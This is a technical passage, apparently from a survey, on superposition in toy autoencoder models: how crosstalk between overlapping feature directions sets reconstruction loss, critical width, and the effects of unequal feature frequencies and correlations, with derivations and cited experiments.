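Li and colleagues describe the difference geometrically, treating each pair as a point whose coordinates are the noise on its active feature and the noise on its inactive one, in standard deviations. Independent points would spread over a disc of radius $\sqrt{2\ln(kn)}$. The actual points form a grid inside a rectangle that extends only to $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ in the active direction, because there are only k active readouts. Errors lie beyond a diagonal line, and the disc extends further towards that line than the rectangle does. For decisions that combine more features, the disc becomes a ball and the rectangle a box.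 Treating the points as independent also gives the correct width for avoiding any error if no two decisions share a feature, because each readout then affects only one decision.

The expected count is larger because, in rare cases, one active feature has an unusually high readout and causes errors with a huge number of inactive partners at once. In one simulation with 1,024 active features among $1{,}024^{64}$, none of the 4,096 random draws had any errors, although the expected number of errors per draw was about $2.8\times10^{19}$.

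That simulation used far more features than is realistic. With $1{,}024^4$ features, about a trillion, the gap is much smaller. The expected count fell to one at 1.23 times the width that the box formula predicts, using finite-size values for the extreme readouts. The choice of threshold mattered far more. At a width 35% above the predicted minimum for the best common threshold, a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error gave no errors on 3,984 of 4,096 draws, whereas the midpoint threshold of 3/2 gave no errors on only 2.

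## How does reconstruction error grow with features per dimension?

A threshold readout only identifies which features are active, but the toy model must also recover their strengths, and its loss is the squared error in those strengths. How fast this loss grows with the number of features per dimension, n/m, depends on how the number of active features changes as the total number of features grows.

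### A fixed number or a fixed share of active features

If the mean squared overlap equals the Welch bound, the crosstalk on a readout has variance

$$\sigma^2 = k\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]\,\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)},$$

where v is the strength of an active feature. With k fixed, n appears only in the last factor, which levels off at 1/m. With the firing probability p fixed, k averages pn, and for large n the variance becomes

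$$\sigma^2 \approx p\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]\left(\frac{n}{m}-1\right).$$

The table compares the two cases for a width of 1,000 and strengths v drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, so the mean of v² is 4/3.

| Features (n) | Features per dimension | Variance with 50 active | Number active at p = 0.005 | Variance at p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.033 | 10 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.060 | 50 | 0.060 |
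| 100,000 | 100 | 0.066 | 500 | 0.660 |

Going from 10 to 100 features per dimension raises the variance by a tenth if the number of active features stays at 50. If each feature keeps its firing probability instead, the same change multiplies the variance by 11. People who claim that a layer can hold far more features with little added error usually assume a fixed number of active features. Guo and colleagues mostly assume a fixed firing probability, with every feature firing independently with the same probability p.

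### From crosstalk to loss

Their random projection approximation has four steps and reduces a trained model with millions of weights to three numbers: the noise variance σ², a common length s for the feature directions and a common bias b.

1. Replace the crosstalk on each feature by a Gaussian variable η with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the feature's own strength.
2. Give every direction the length s. Storing a feature along such a direction and reading it back along the same direction multiplies it by s², so the output is ReLU(s²(x + η) + b).
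3. Average the squared error over inactive features and over active ones, and weight the two averages by 1 − p and p.
4. Choose s and b to minimise the result.

The loss per feature is therefore

$$L = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(s^2\eta+b)^2\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(s^2(v+\eta)+b)-v\big)^2\big].$$

The name comes from the case m ≪ n, where σ² is nearly the same as for random directions.

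The first term is leakage, the noise that gets through the ReLU on inactive features. Write the bias as b = −βσ, so that β counts noise standard deviations. If s is close to 1, the leakage is $\sigma^2\ell(\beta)$, with

$$\ell(\beta) = (1+\beta^2)\,Q(\beta) - \beta\,\varphi(\beta),$$

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Q its upper tail probability. Without a bias, the ReLU removes the negative half of the noise and ℓ is 0.5. A bias of one standard deviation lowers it to 0.075, two to 0.0058 and three to 0.0002.

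The bias also subtracts βσ from every active feature. When the noise is small compared with typical strengths, the ReLU rarely affects active features, and the output is close to s²(v + η) − βσ. The model can compensate by lengthening its directions. If s² = 1 + a, the error on an active feature is about av − βσ + η, with mean square

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(av-\beta\sigma)^2\big] + \sigma^2.$$

The best choice is $a = \beta\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[v]/\mathbb{E}[v^2]$, which leaves

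$$\beta^2\sigma^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathbb{E}[v^2]} + \sigma^2.$$

The first part is distortion, which exists only because strengths vary. The bias subtracts a constant, while lengthening adds an amount proportional to the strength, so the two can cancel exactly at only one strength. For strengths uniform between 0 and 2 and a bias of −0.2, the best a is 0.15. A feature of strength 4/3 then comes out right, one of strength 2 comes out as 2.1, and one of strength 0.5 as about 0.38. Lengthening removes three quarters of the squared error that the bias causes. Lengthening would remove all of that error if every active feature had the same strength.

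Adding the pieces gives the loss per feature for small noise and small p:

$$L \approx \sigma^2\left\{\ell(\beta) + p\left[\beta^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathbb{E}[v^2]} + 1\right]\right\}.$$

### The best bias

Leakage affects nearly all features, while distortion affects only the active ones, a fraction p. A stronger bias is worth its cost until leakage has fallen to about the same order as p. Since ℓ(β) shrinks roughly like $e^{-\beta^2/2}$, this happens near

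$$\beta \approx \sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}.$$

For very small p, β² is large and distortion is the biggest of the three terms. Substituting β and $\sigma^2 \approx p\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]\,n/m$, the factor E[v²] cancels, and the loss per feature becomes

$$L \approx 2\,\mathrm{Var}(v)\,p^2\,\frac{n}{m}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

At fixed p, the loss per feature is proportional to the number of features per dimension. One factor of p is the chance that the feature is active and so suffers distortion. The other comes from the noise, which grows with the number of other active features. Summed over all features and written in terms of the mean number active, k = pn, the loss is

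$$2\,\mathrm{Var}(v)\,\frac{k^2}{m}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}.$$

Doubling the number of features from 10,000 to 20,000 raises this total by only 13% if k stays at 50, but quadruples it if p stays fixed.

*Statistical Estimation* (2014) derives the same threshold for a simpler problem, recovering a mostly zero signal from Gaussian noise by soft thresholding. This method moves each measurement towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. When a fraction ε of the entries are nonzero, the best threshold is about $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ standard deviations and the worst-case error is about $2\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times the noise variance. For signals that cannot be negative, soft thresholding is the same as a bias followed by a ReLU. The toy model's loss is this worst-case error multiplied by Var(v)/E[v²], which is 1/4 for strengths uniform between 0 and 2. It is smaller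 because lengthening the directions undoes part of the shift.

The logarithm grows so slowly that distortion is rarely much larger than the other two terms. It exceeds the noise term tenfold only when p is below about one in 80 billion. At p = 0.005, the asymptotic formula gives a best bias of 3.3 standard deviations, but minimising the small-noise loss directly gives about 2.4. At that bias, distortion makes up half of the loss, noise on active features a little over a third, and leakage the remaining 13%. The formula for L is only about 4% too low at this p, because its overestimate of the bias nearly offsets the two terms it omits.

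Cowsik and colleagues derived the same growth earlier for strengths between 0 and 1. They found an upper bound of order $p^2(n/m)\ln(1/p)$ and a lower bound of order $p^2\,n/m$ that applies to any function acting on each readout separately. The lower bound assumes that the function is told which features are active. Its only other input is v + η, in which the noise hides part of the exact strength. A better activation function could therefore reduce the error by at most a factor of order $\ln(1/p)$. In the example with p = 0.005, the noise term alone is 36% of the small-noise loss, so the reduction could not exceed a factor of about 2.8. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that most of the error in such models is in the values of the active features, and that modifying the activation function only to detect active features better cannot remove it.

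Even so, the ReLU model does far better than the best linear readout, which at ten features per dimension loses 90% of each feature's variance at any p. With a ReLU and a bias, the Gaussian loss is about 16% of the variance at p = 0.005 and falls further as features become rarer.

All of this depends on treating crosstalk as noise, and rigorous results exist only for related models. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds for a version with no bias, feature strengths symmetric around zero, and an odd power such as t³ in place of the ReLU. In the cubic version, with more than m³ very rare features, superposition reduces the total loss by an amount of order pm³, compared with a reduction of order pm when feature directions are perpendicular.

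### Representing a feature or dropping it

A model need not represent every feature. It can give a feature's direction zero length and output a constant instead. The best constant is the feature's mean, pE[v], and the loss is then the feature's variance,

$$L_{\mathrm{drop}} = p\,\mathbb{E}[v^2] - p^2\,\mathbb{E}[v]^2,$$

which does not depend on the width. At p = 0.005 and strengths between 0 and 2, it is 0.0066.

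Some superposition always reduces reconstruction error when features are rare, for the same reason that two rare features can share a single dimension. Guo and colleagues start from m perpendicular directions and add one more feature, opposite to an existing one. If each feature is active with probability p, with strength uniform between 0 and 2, this removes 4p/3 − p² of error and adds 4p²/3. At p = 0.005, it removes about 200 times as much error as it adds.

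Each further feature adds noise to all the others, and the returns diminish. If the model represents r features, with r much larger than m, each of them has a loss of

$$L_{\mathrm{rep}}(r) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(v)\,p^2\,\frac{r}{m}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

The total over the represented features grows as r², so adding one feature costs twice $L_{\mathrm{rep}}(r)$. Half of this is the new feature's own error and half is the extra noise it causes elsewhere. The model should keep adding features until this cost equals $L_{\mathrm{drop}}$, which for small p happens at

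$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{4\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}\;\frac{m}{p\,\ln(1/p)}.$$

The best number of represented features is thus proportional to the width, and it reaches n at the critical width

$$m^* = \frac{4\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathbb{E}[v^2]}\;pn\,\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

For strengths uniform between 0 and 2, the first factor equals 1. Representing every feature then requires fewer than 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per dimension, a limit of 38 at p = 0.005 and 145 at p = 0.001.

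Comparing a single feature's loss when represented with its loss when dropped, while ignoring the effect on its neighbours, would give half this critical width. Between the two widths, representing any one feature lowers its own loss, but dropping some features still reduces the total loss because the rest can be reconstructed more accurately.

Substituting the best r back into the loss gives a simple curve. The average loss per feature is

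$$L_{\mathrm{drop}}\left(1-\frac{m}{2m^*}\right)\ \text{ for } m<m^*, \qquad L_{\mathrm{drop}}\,\frac{m^*}{2m}\ \text{ for } m>m^*.$$

The two pieces meet at half of $L_{\mathrm{drop}}$ with the same slope, so the loss has no jump or corner at the critical width. In narrow layers, the dropped features dominate the loss, which is roughly proportional to pn. Well above the critical width, crosstalk dominates, and the loss falls as 1/m and grows roughly as the square of pn.

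The critical width has the form k ln(n/k), which also appears in compressed sensing. Guo and colleagues relate it to the result of Ivanitskiy and colleagues that a threshold can identify up to about m/ln n active features, and suggest that full representation stops being worthwhile at about the width where thresholding stops working. The two widths grow in a similar way but differ in size. With 50 active features among 10,000, a threshold readout needs about 2,500 dimensions to identify on/off features without any error, nearly ten times the predicted critical width, because exact identification allows no mistakes, while many small mistakes can add little to squared error.

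### What trained models do

To test the theory, Guo and colleagues trained the toy model at a range of widths, with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. The setup did not favour any feature over another. Every model started from random unit-length directions with zero biases and trained for 30,000 steps, each on a fresh batch of inputs.

In narrow models, the features split into two groups. One had directions of length near 1, with nearly equal lengths and biases, and the other had directions of almost zero length. The first group grew with the width, and from a width of about 350 it included all the features. Guo and colleagues define the critical width as the smallest width at which the lengths form a single cluster.

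They count represented features by the ratio

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4},$$

where $s_i$ is the length of direction i. It equals r exactly if r directions share one length and the others vanish. The fraction r/n rose continuously to 1, which is why they call the change a continuous phase transition. At every width the models represented more features than they had dimensions, including those that dropped most of their features.

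The loss decreased slowly with width below the transition and approximately as 1/m above it. Liu and colleagues had observed the 1/m decline earlier, but they adjusted the optimiser to push all directions towards unit length, which made it hard for their models to drop features. The later experiments show that models reach the same regime without this adjustment if they are wide enough.

Varying the mean number of active features, pn, moved the transition as predicted. When Guo and colleagues divided each width by pn ln(1/p), the transitions for different values of pn lined up. At a fixed width, the loss grew approximately as the square of pn above the critical width and approximately in proportion to pn below it. Repeating several settings with ten random seeds gave variations too small to see in their plots, and training for 50,000 steps did not change the results.

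Two details of the prediction failed. The formula for r implies a constant number of represented features per dimension throughout the partial phase, but in the trained models this ratio peaked near the transition. Guo and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the condition ln(1/p) ≫ 1, which no feasible experiment satisfies. The biases of dropped features also tended to settle at negative values instead of the small positive optimum, pE[v]. A negative bias makes a dropped feature's output zero, so the gradient that would correct the bias is also zero. At p = 0.005, the negative bias adds only 0.4% to the loss of a dropped feature.

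### Which neglected terms matter

For 10,000 features with 50 active, the formula gives a critical width of 50 × ln 200, or about 265. The trained models represented all the features only at widths of about 350 or more.

Most of the difference comes from the assumption of small noise, which fails at the transition. At a width of 265, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a bias of 2.4 standard deviations is about 1.2, more than the average strength of an active feature. The ReLU then sets many active features to zero, contrary to the assumption that it barely changes them. Making features rarer does not fix this, because at the critical width given by the formula, the asymptotic bias $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$ equals $\mathbb{E}[v^2]/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}$ for any p, or 1.63 for strengths between 0 and 2. The assumption has to fail there because representing a feature causes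 as much error as dropping it only when the distortion is comparable to the feature itself.

The growth rate pn ln(1/p) survives, but the constant in front of it changes. As p goes to zero, the noise itself becomes negligible at the transition while the threshold $\theta = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$ stays finite. Active features weaker than θ come out as zero, and the model subtracts θ from the others and rescales them. For strengths uniform between 0 and 2, the best rescaling recovers a share

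$$\frac{(2-\theta)(4+\theta)^2}{32}$$

of a feature's mean square. Since θ² is proportional to the number of represented features, the model does best by maximising θ² times this share. The maximum is at θ ≈ 1.43, and the critical width becomes 1.30 pn ln(1/p). That is 344 dimensions in the experiment.

The close match with 350 is partly luck, because the estimate ignores noise and leakage, which are substantial at p = 0.005. Including them and numerically minimising the full Gaussian loss with exactly 50 active features gives a similar answer, roughly 340. In this calculation the threshold at the transition is about 1.1, so more than half of all activations come out as zero or nearly so. A model that has just reached full representation therefore has a direction for every feature but reconstructs a feature only when its activation is strong.

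The same breakdown explains why the formula for m* is wrong about the effect of varying strengths. The formula makes the critical width proportional to Var(v), and therefore zero when all active features have the same strength. Guo and colleagues varied the spread of the strengths in models with 16 active features on average and found that the critical width instead falls as the spread increases. Their numerical minimisation, which does not assume small noise, reproduces this. In the limit of small p, features of identical strength remain readable as long as the threshold stays below that strength. This requires 2pn ln(1/p) dimensions, more than for strengths spread between 0 and 2.

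The closed formula for the loss is more reliable away from the transition. The next table gives the loss per feature for 10,000 features at p = 0.005, as a percentage of $L_{\mathrm{drop}}$. The values in the last column come from minimising the full Gaussian loss with exactly 50 active features.

| Width (m) | Features per dimension | Closed formula | Full Gaussian loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 27% | 36% |
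| 1,000 | 10 | 13% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 4,000 | 2.5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

In narrow layers the formula gives too low a value, mainly because it leaves out the effect of lengthening on the noise. At a width of 1,000, the best s² is about 1.5, which more than doubles the noise power in the output. In wide layers the formula gives too high a value because it uses n/m instead of n/m − 1. At 2.5 features per dimension, this substitution alone overstates the noise variance by two thirds. The two errors happen to cancel at a width of 2,000.

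Variation in the number of active features, k, affects reconstruction error less than it affects the number of false alarms. When 50 features are active on average, it raises the small-noise loss by about 3%. The effect is larger when fewer features are active, because the relative variance of k is about 1/(pn).

The last source of error in the prediction is the assumption that crosstalk is Gaussian. Above the transition, the predicted loss is slightly higher than the measured loss because trained directions produce crosstalk with a thinner positive tail than a Gaussian of the same variance, and only the positive tail passes through the ReLU. Guo and colleagues find that this skew depends mainly on m/n and disappears as m/n goes to zero, so the Gaussian approximation is most accurate in layers with many features per dimension.

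## What changes when features differ in frequency or occur together?

The random model of crosstalk assumes that all features fire equally often and independently of one another. Real data violate both assumptions, because word frequencies fall off roughly as a power of rank and related words tend to appear in the same texts. Training can exploit these patterns by giving common features more room or by aligning features that occur together.

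### Power-law frequencies in the toy model

Liu and colleagues trained the toy model on independent features ranked from most to least frequent, with the firing probability of feature i proportional to $i^{-a}$. They varied a from 0 to 2. At a = 0 all features are equally frequent, and at a = 1 the tenth feature fires a tenth as often as the first. Most of their models had 1,000 features, with one active on average, and widths between 10 and 100.

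Weight decay controlled the degree of superposition in the experiments. This term in the optimiser normally shrinks all weights a little at every step, and when it is strong enough, only the features that reduce the loss most keep a direction. Replacing the shrinkage with a term that pulled the length of every direction towards 1 had the opposite effect, and even rare features stayed represented.

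Under weak superposition, the model stores the r most frequent features and drops the rest. The loss, summed over features, is then close to

$$\mathbb{E}[v^2]\sum_{i>r} p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the firing probability of feature i. If r is about equal to the width and a is above 1, this falls as $m^{-(a-1)}$ when there are many more features than dimensions. At a = 1.2, doubling the width removes only 13% of the loss.

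Under strong superposition, the loss fell approximately as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. In larger models with 10,240 features, the fitted exponents were 1.01 for frequencies that declined exponentially with rank, 1.0 for a power law with a = 1.2 and 0.89 for a linear decline. The random model predicts this insensitivity because, if every squared overlap averages 1/m, the crosstalk variance depends on the total firing probability and not on how that total is split among the features.

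However, the lengths of the trained directions formed two groups, slightly above 1 for frequent features and slightly below 1 for rare ones. The longer group had about m²/2 members, or all n when m²/2 exceeded n. The number m²/2 is close to m(m + 1)/2, the largest possible size of a real equiangular tight frame, and the mean squared overlap within the group matched the Welch bound. This match alone is weak evidence, because for m²/2 directions the bound is only a fraction 2/m below the value for random directions.

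The variance of the absolute overlaps is a better test. It is zero in an equiangular tight frame and about 0.36/m for random directions. In most of the trained models it was much smaller than the random value, especially when the features had similar frequencies. The frequent features had therefore moved far from their random starting positions towards equal overlaps. At large a, the variance exceeded the random value, so the resemblance to an equiangular tight frame disappears when frequencies are very uneven. The rare features had mean squared overlaps above 1/m, in some models close to 1.

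Across the whole range of a, Liu and colleagues found that the loss under strong superposition falls roughly as

$$m^{-\max(1,\ 2(a-1))}.$$

One exponent is attributed to frequent features and the other to rare ones. Frequent features have squared overlaps of about $1/m$ and contribute a loss proportional to $1/m$. Rare features, those ranked beyond about $m^2/2$, may have overlaps that do not shrink as the layer width $m$ grows. Their contribution is then proportional to their total firing probability, which falls as $(m^2)^{1-a} = m^{-2(a-1)}$ when $a > 1$.

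It is less clear why the loss follows the larger exponent. A sum of two power laws with fixed coefficients eventually follows the one that falls more slowly, which at a = 1.2 would give an exponent of 0.4 instead of the observed 1. The rare features must therefore contribute little at these widths, or be represented better as the layer widens. Liu and colleagues suggest that training tends towards whichever arrangement makes the loss fall faster, but they cannot derive the rule and present it as an observation. The rule also depends on the range of widths. Between 50 and 150 dimensions, where m²/2 exceeds the 1,000 features, the exponent stayed near 1 for a below 1.5 but rose more slowly than 2(a − 1) above that.

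### Leverage as a share of the dimensions

Dividing features into frequent and rare is a simplification, because the amount of space a network gives each feature can vary continuously. The leverage $h_i$, the share of a feature's variance that the best untied linear readout recovers, also measures this space, because the leverages of all features add up to m. A feature perpendicular to all others has a leverage of 1 and so takes up a whole dimension, while each feature in an isolated opposite pair has a leverage of 1/2.

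A short calculation connects leverage to crosstalk. Take unit-length directions, let $\lambda_e$ be the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix G, and let $V_{ie}$ be the i-th entry of the corresponding unit eigenvector. If $q_i$ is the sum of feature i's squared overlaps with all the others, then

$$\sum_e V_{ie}^2 = h_i, \qquad \sum_e \lambda_e V_{ie}^2 = G_{ii} = 1, \qquad \sum_e \lambda_e^2 V_{ie}^2 = (G^2)_{ii} = 1 + q_i .$$

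Treat $V_{ie}^2/h_i$ as weights, which add up to 1. The weighted mean of the eigenvalues is then $1/h_i$. Writing $U_i$ for their weighted variance gives

$$q_i = \frac{1}{h_i} - 1 + h_i U_i .$$

In a tight frame, $U_i$ is zero. If the frame is nearly tight and p now stands for the average firing probability, the crosstalk on feature i has a variance of about

$$p\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]\left(\frac{1}{h_i}-1\right),$$

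which is nearly proportional to $1/h_i$ when the leverage is small.

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average leverage is 0.1 and the squared overlaps of a typical feature sum to 9. Doubling a feature's leverage to 0.2 reduces the sum to 4. Doing this for 100 features lowers the total leverage of the other 9,900 by 10, which raises their sums by only about 1%.

### Why unequal frequencies lower the loss

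Guo and colleagues also trained the toy model with power-law frequencies and no weight decay, and found that the loss fell as a increased. Their random projection approximation misses this effect because it gives every represented feature the same crosstalk variance. For a layer that represents all features, the asymptotic loss it predicts therefore depends only on the average firing probability.

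Letting each feature have its own length, bias and leverage explains why the loss falls when features differ in frequency but their average firing probability stays the same. For fixed settings, a feature's expected loss is a linear function of its firing probability. If the model kept the settings that are best for equal frequencies, the lower loss on rare features would therefore exactly offset the higher loss on frequent ones. Any adjustment training makes from there can only lower the loss. For small differences in frequency, the reduction is proportional to the sum of the squared deviations of the firing probabilities $p_i$ from their mean.

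The adjustment gives frequent features more leverage. A rough version of the argument shows how much. Suppose each feature's loss is proportional to $p_i/h_i$, as the small-noise formula implies apart from a logarithm. Minimising the total with the leverages fixed to sum to m makes $h_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$, so a feature that is four times as frequent as another gets twice the leverage. For many power-law features, the loss is then multiplied by

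$$\frac{1-a}{(1-a/2)^2}$$

for moderate values of a below 1. This factor is 0.99 at a = 0.2, 0.89 at a = 0.5 and 0.56 at a = 0.8.

Frequent features also have less negative biases and shorter directions in the trained models. Both follow from their lower crosstalk, because the bias has less to filter out and the direction needs less extra length to compensate for the bias. Liu and colleagues observed the opposite relation between length and frequency. This may be because the pull towards unit length in their setup keeps the loss from shrinking the directions of rare features.

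Unequal frequencies lower the loss but raise the critical width at which the model represents every feature. Dropping a very rare feature adds little to the loss, so the layer must be wider before representing it becomes worthwhile.

Guo and colleagues tested the leverage argument on 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with 10 active on average and a = 0.2. Every feature's squared overlaps closely matched $1/h_i - 1$, so neglecting $U_i$ caused little error in this test. The theory also correctly predicted the direction in which lengths, biases and leverages change with frequency, but it overestimated the size of the changes. It assumes small deviations from the average frequency, but even at a = 0.2 the most frequent feature fires about five times as often as the average one.

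Another weakness is the assumption that a feature's overlaps are spread over all the others regardless of their frequency. In the models of Liu and colleagues, the frequent features had especially small overlaps with one another, so crosstalk depends on which features overlap and not only on a feature's leverage. Very uneven frequencies also blur the division into represented and dropped features, which is clear up to about a = 1, but at a = 2 feature lengths vary continuously.

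### Separate subspaces

Ivanov and colleagues study the same sharing of dimensions through the m by m matrix $WW^\top$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G but, unlike G, does not change when the features are renumbered. Each eigenspace of $WW^\top$ is a set of directions that the matrix scales by the same factor. For each feature, Ivanov and colleagues define a spectral measure, which gives the share of the feature's squared length that lies in each eigenspace. Two features overlap only through eigenspaces in which both have a nonzero component.

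Ivanov and colleagues compare leverage with the dimensionality defined by Elhage and colleagues, which for unit-length directions is $1/(1+q_i)$. The formula for $q_i$ shows that dimensionality cannot exceed leverage. The two are equal only if $U_i$ is zero, meaning the feature lies within a single eigenspace. Since leverages add up to m, the dimensionalities can add up to m only if every feature lies within a single eigenspace. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the features then split into groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and that each group forms a tight frame.

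Such groups allow unequal leverage without any contribution from $U_i$. For example, 1,000 frequent features could form a tight frame in 400 dimensions and 9,000 rare ones a tight frame in the remaining 600. Each frequent feature would have a leverage of 0.4 and squared overlaps summing to 1.5, compared with 0.067 and 14 for each rare feature. This arrangement is an exception to Guo and colleagues' claim that the neglected term cannot vanish when leverages differ.

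In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 equally frequent features and widths from 16 to 512, Ivanov and colleagues found that the feature dimensionalities added up to almost exactly the layer width, m. This result is less informative for narrow layers, because random directions would reach about 98.6% of the maximum at a width of 16, compared with 67% at a width of 512. Features also spread over more eigenspaces when they were sparser, which is where noise models apply best. For unequal firing probabilities, the paper has only plots, which show a similar pattern.

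### Does the loss grow linearly or quadratically with activity?

The results of the two sets of toy-model experiments appear to conflict on how the loss depends on pn, the mean number of active features. Liu and colleagues found that the loss is roughly proportional to pn at any given degree of superposition, but Guo and colleagues found that it grows nearly quadratically with pn in layers that represent every feature.

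| | Liu and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | summed over features | averaged over features |
| Features (n) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Frequencies | power law, a = 1 | equal |
| Mean number active | 1 to 7.5 | much larger than 1 in the theory |
| Lengths of directions | adjusted by the optimiser | free |

The different definitions of loss cannot explain the disagreement, because they differ only by a factor of n, which stayed fixed in both comparisons. The papers disagree only about full representation. When the model drops most features, the loss from dropped features is proportional to pn in both papers.

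The number of active features explains part of the difference. When pn is well below 1, an input with any active features usually has just one. Making features more frequent then produces more inputs with errors, but the error on each stays about the same, so the loss grows in proportion to pn. When many features are active, each one also adds crosstalk to all the others, and the loss grows quadratically in pn. The scan by Liu and colleagues starts between these two regimes.

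The scan ends at 7.5 active features, where the critical width for equal frequencies is about 48, not far below the scan's width of 63. This close to the transition, the error on a represented feature is no longer small compared with the error from dropping it, which again slows the growth in loss. For 1,000 equally frequent features in 63 dimensions, the minimum of the full Gaussian loss grows a little over twentyfold across the scan. Proportional growth would give a factor of 7.5 and quadratic growth a factor of 56.

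Unequal frequencies may account for the rest. At the top of the scan, feature i fires with probability 1/i, so the most frequent feature is active on every input and the ten most frequent supply 39% of all activity. If the model gives these features nearly a dimension each, which is a conjecture, their activity adds little crosstalk.

### When variances no longer add

Features that differ only in frequency still fire independently, so the variances of their contributions to the crosstalk add up. Correlated features break this rule. Suppose an absent feature has overlaps $u_1$ and $u_2$ with two other features, whose strengths each have variance s and whose correlation is ρ. The crosstalk $u_1x_1 + u_2x_2$ has variance

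$$s\left(u_1^2 + u_2^2 + 2\rho\,u_1u_2\right).$$

The independent model keeps only the first two terms. With both overlaps equal to 0.1, the variance is 0.02s for independent features but 0.04s for features with a correlation of 1. If one overlap is 0.1 and the other −0.1, a correlation of 1 makes the variance zero.

For random directions, the product $u_1u_2$ is positive as often as negative, so the extra term averages to zero over placements. The formula for average crosstalk variance therefore still holds when features are correlated, as long as the directions don't depend on that correlation. It fails when training makes the overlaps depend on which features occur together.

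Guo and colleagues examined a form of correlation that training cannot exploit in this way. They varied how much the number of active features, k, fluctuates, but chose which features were active at random, so every pair was equally correlated. With 10,000 features and 20 active on average, a correlation of only about 0.0009 between every pair raises the variance of k from 20 to 200. Larger fluctuations in k increased the critical width and also increased the loss at widths above it.

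Correlation between particular features can instead reduce the loss, because a feature's crosstalk then carries information about the feature itself. For example, a model may have one dimension for two on-or-off features, each active with probability 0.01. It can store them in opposite directions and use a ReLU, store them in the same direction and output half their sum for each, or store one exactly and output the mean of the other. The table gives the expected squared error, summed over both features.

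| Arrangement | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions with a ReLU | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| Same direction, half the sum | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| One stored, one dropped | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

When two features have a correlation of 0.5, both are active about 50 times as often as when they are independent. Opposite directions fail only when both features are active, so at this correlation they become slightly worse than dropping a feature. The best choice is then a shared direction, which gives the correct answer whenever both features are active because each supplies half of the other's readout.

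### Constructive interference

Prieto and colleagues call this helpful crosstalk constructive interference and show when it can work for many features at once. The relevant property is the rank of the features' covariance matrix, which is the number of independent ways in which they vary. If it is no larger than the width m, a tied linear readout can recover every feature exactly, after a constant offset. The crosstalk on feature i, measured from its mean, is then

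$$(1-|w_i|^2)\,x_i ,$$

so it supplies exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own short direction leaves out. For two perfectly correlated features in one dimension, each direction has a squared length of 1/2 and the crosstalk provides the other half.

Real covariance matrices are only approximately low-rank. The total squared error of the best linear readout is the sum of the n − m smallest eigenvalues of the covariance. For independent features of equal variance s, this minimum is s(n − m). If a few patterns of co-occurrence explain most of the variance, the error can be far smaller.

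Weight decay favours this solution because it penalises the total squared length of the directions. A linear projection needs a total of only m. Filtering crosstalk with a ReLU needs a length near 1 for every represented feature, so the total is about n if the model represents them all. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the total is 1,000 with the projection and about 10,000 with the ReLU. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, strong weight decay removed features instead, because the features were independent and had no shared patterns to exploit.

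To see which solution training produces, Prieto and colleagues first used 12 artificial features whose correlations follow a cycle, like those of the months. Below six dimensions, a model with a ReLU arranged the features in the same circle as a purely linear model. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed negative crosstalk. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own perpendicular direction and the circle disappeared.

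They then trained the toy model on text from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. At a width of 200, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened by a width of 800 but returned when the model was trained with weight decay. The months formed a circle that matched their correlations in the text, where January appears more often with February and December than with August. A linear readout recovered 98% of the variance in the month features even though no two of their directions were perpendicular.

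Constructive interference and filtering can work together, as they do for the word "Christmas". When it is the only word in the input, the model reads it back as about 0.2 instead of 1. Related words such as "December" raise this value, and crosstalk improved the readout in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas". A negative bias keeps the output near zero when these related words appear without "Christmas". The readout of "Beatles" depends even more on context. The model recovers more than half of its variance on real text but almost none when the word appears alone.

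The balance between the two mechanisms varies with word frequency. In a model of width 800, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if the readout explained at least half of its variance. By this standard, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed the ReLU. They have no general theory of when each mechanism dominates, and they analyze only tied readouts.

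Words can cluster by meaning even when the model stores them inaccurately. Words for which the model recovered less than 30% of the variance still clustered this way, because a model can place a word near the words it usually occurs with without being able to tell them apart. Circles can also form when features are uncorrelated. In a network trained to add numbers modulo 113, the embeddings formed circles although every pair of numbers occurred equally often. The network's calculation required the sine and cosine of an angle, and plotting the numbers by those two values produces a circle. Prieto and colleagues therefore propose checking whether the geometry matches how often the features occur together before attributing it to superposition.

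## Do language models show the overlaps that the random model predicts?

The matrix W gives every feature direction in a toy model, but nobody has such a list for a language model. Liu and colleagues therefore extended their toy-model study by treating tokens as features and the rows of the output layer, one per token, as their directions. In its last step, a language model takes the inner product of the final hidden vector with each row and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. The number of features n is then the vocabulary size, about 50,000 in many models, and m is the model's width.

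### Tokens as features

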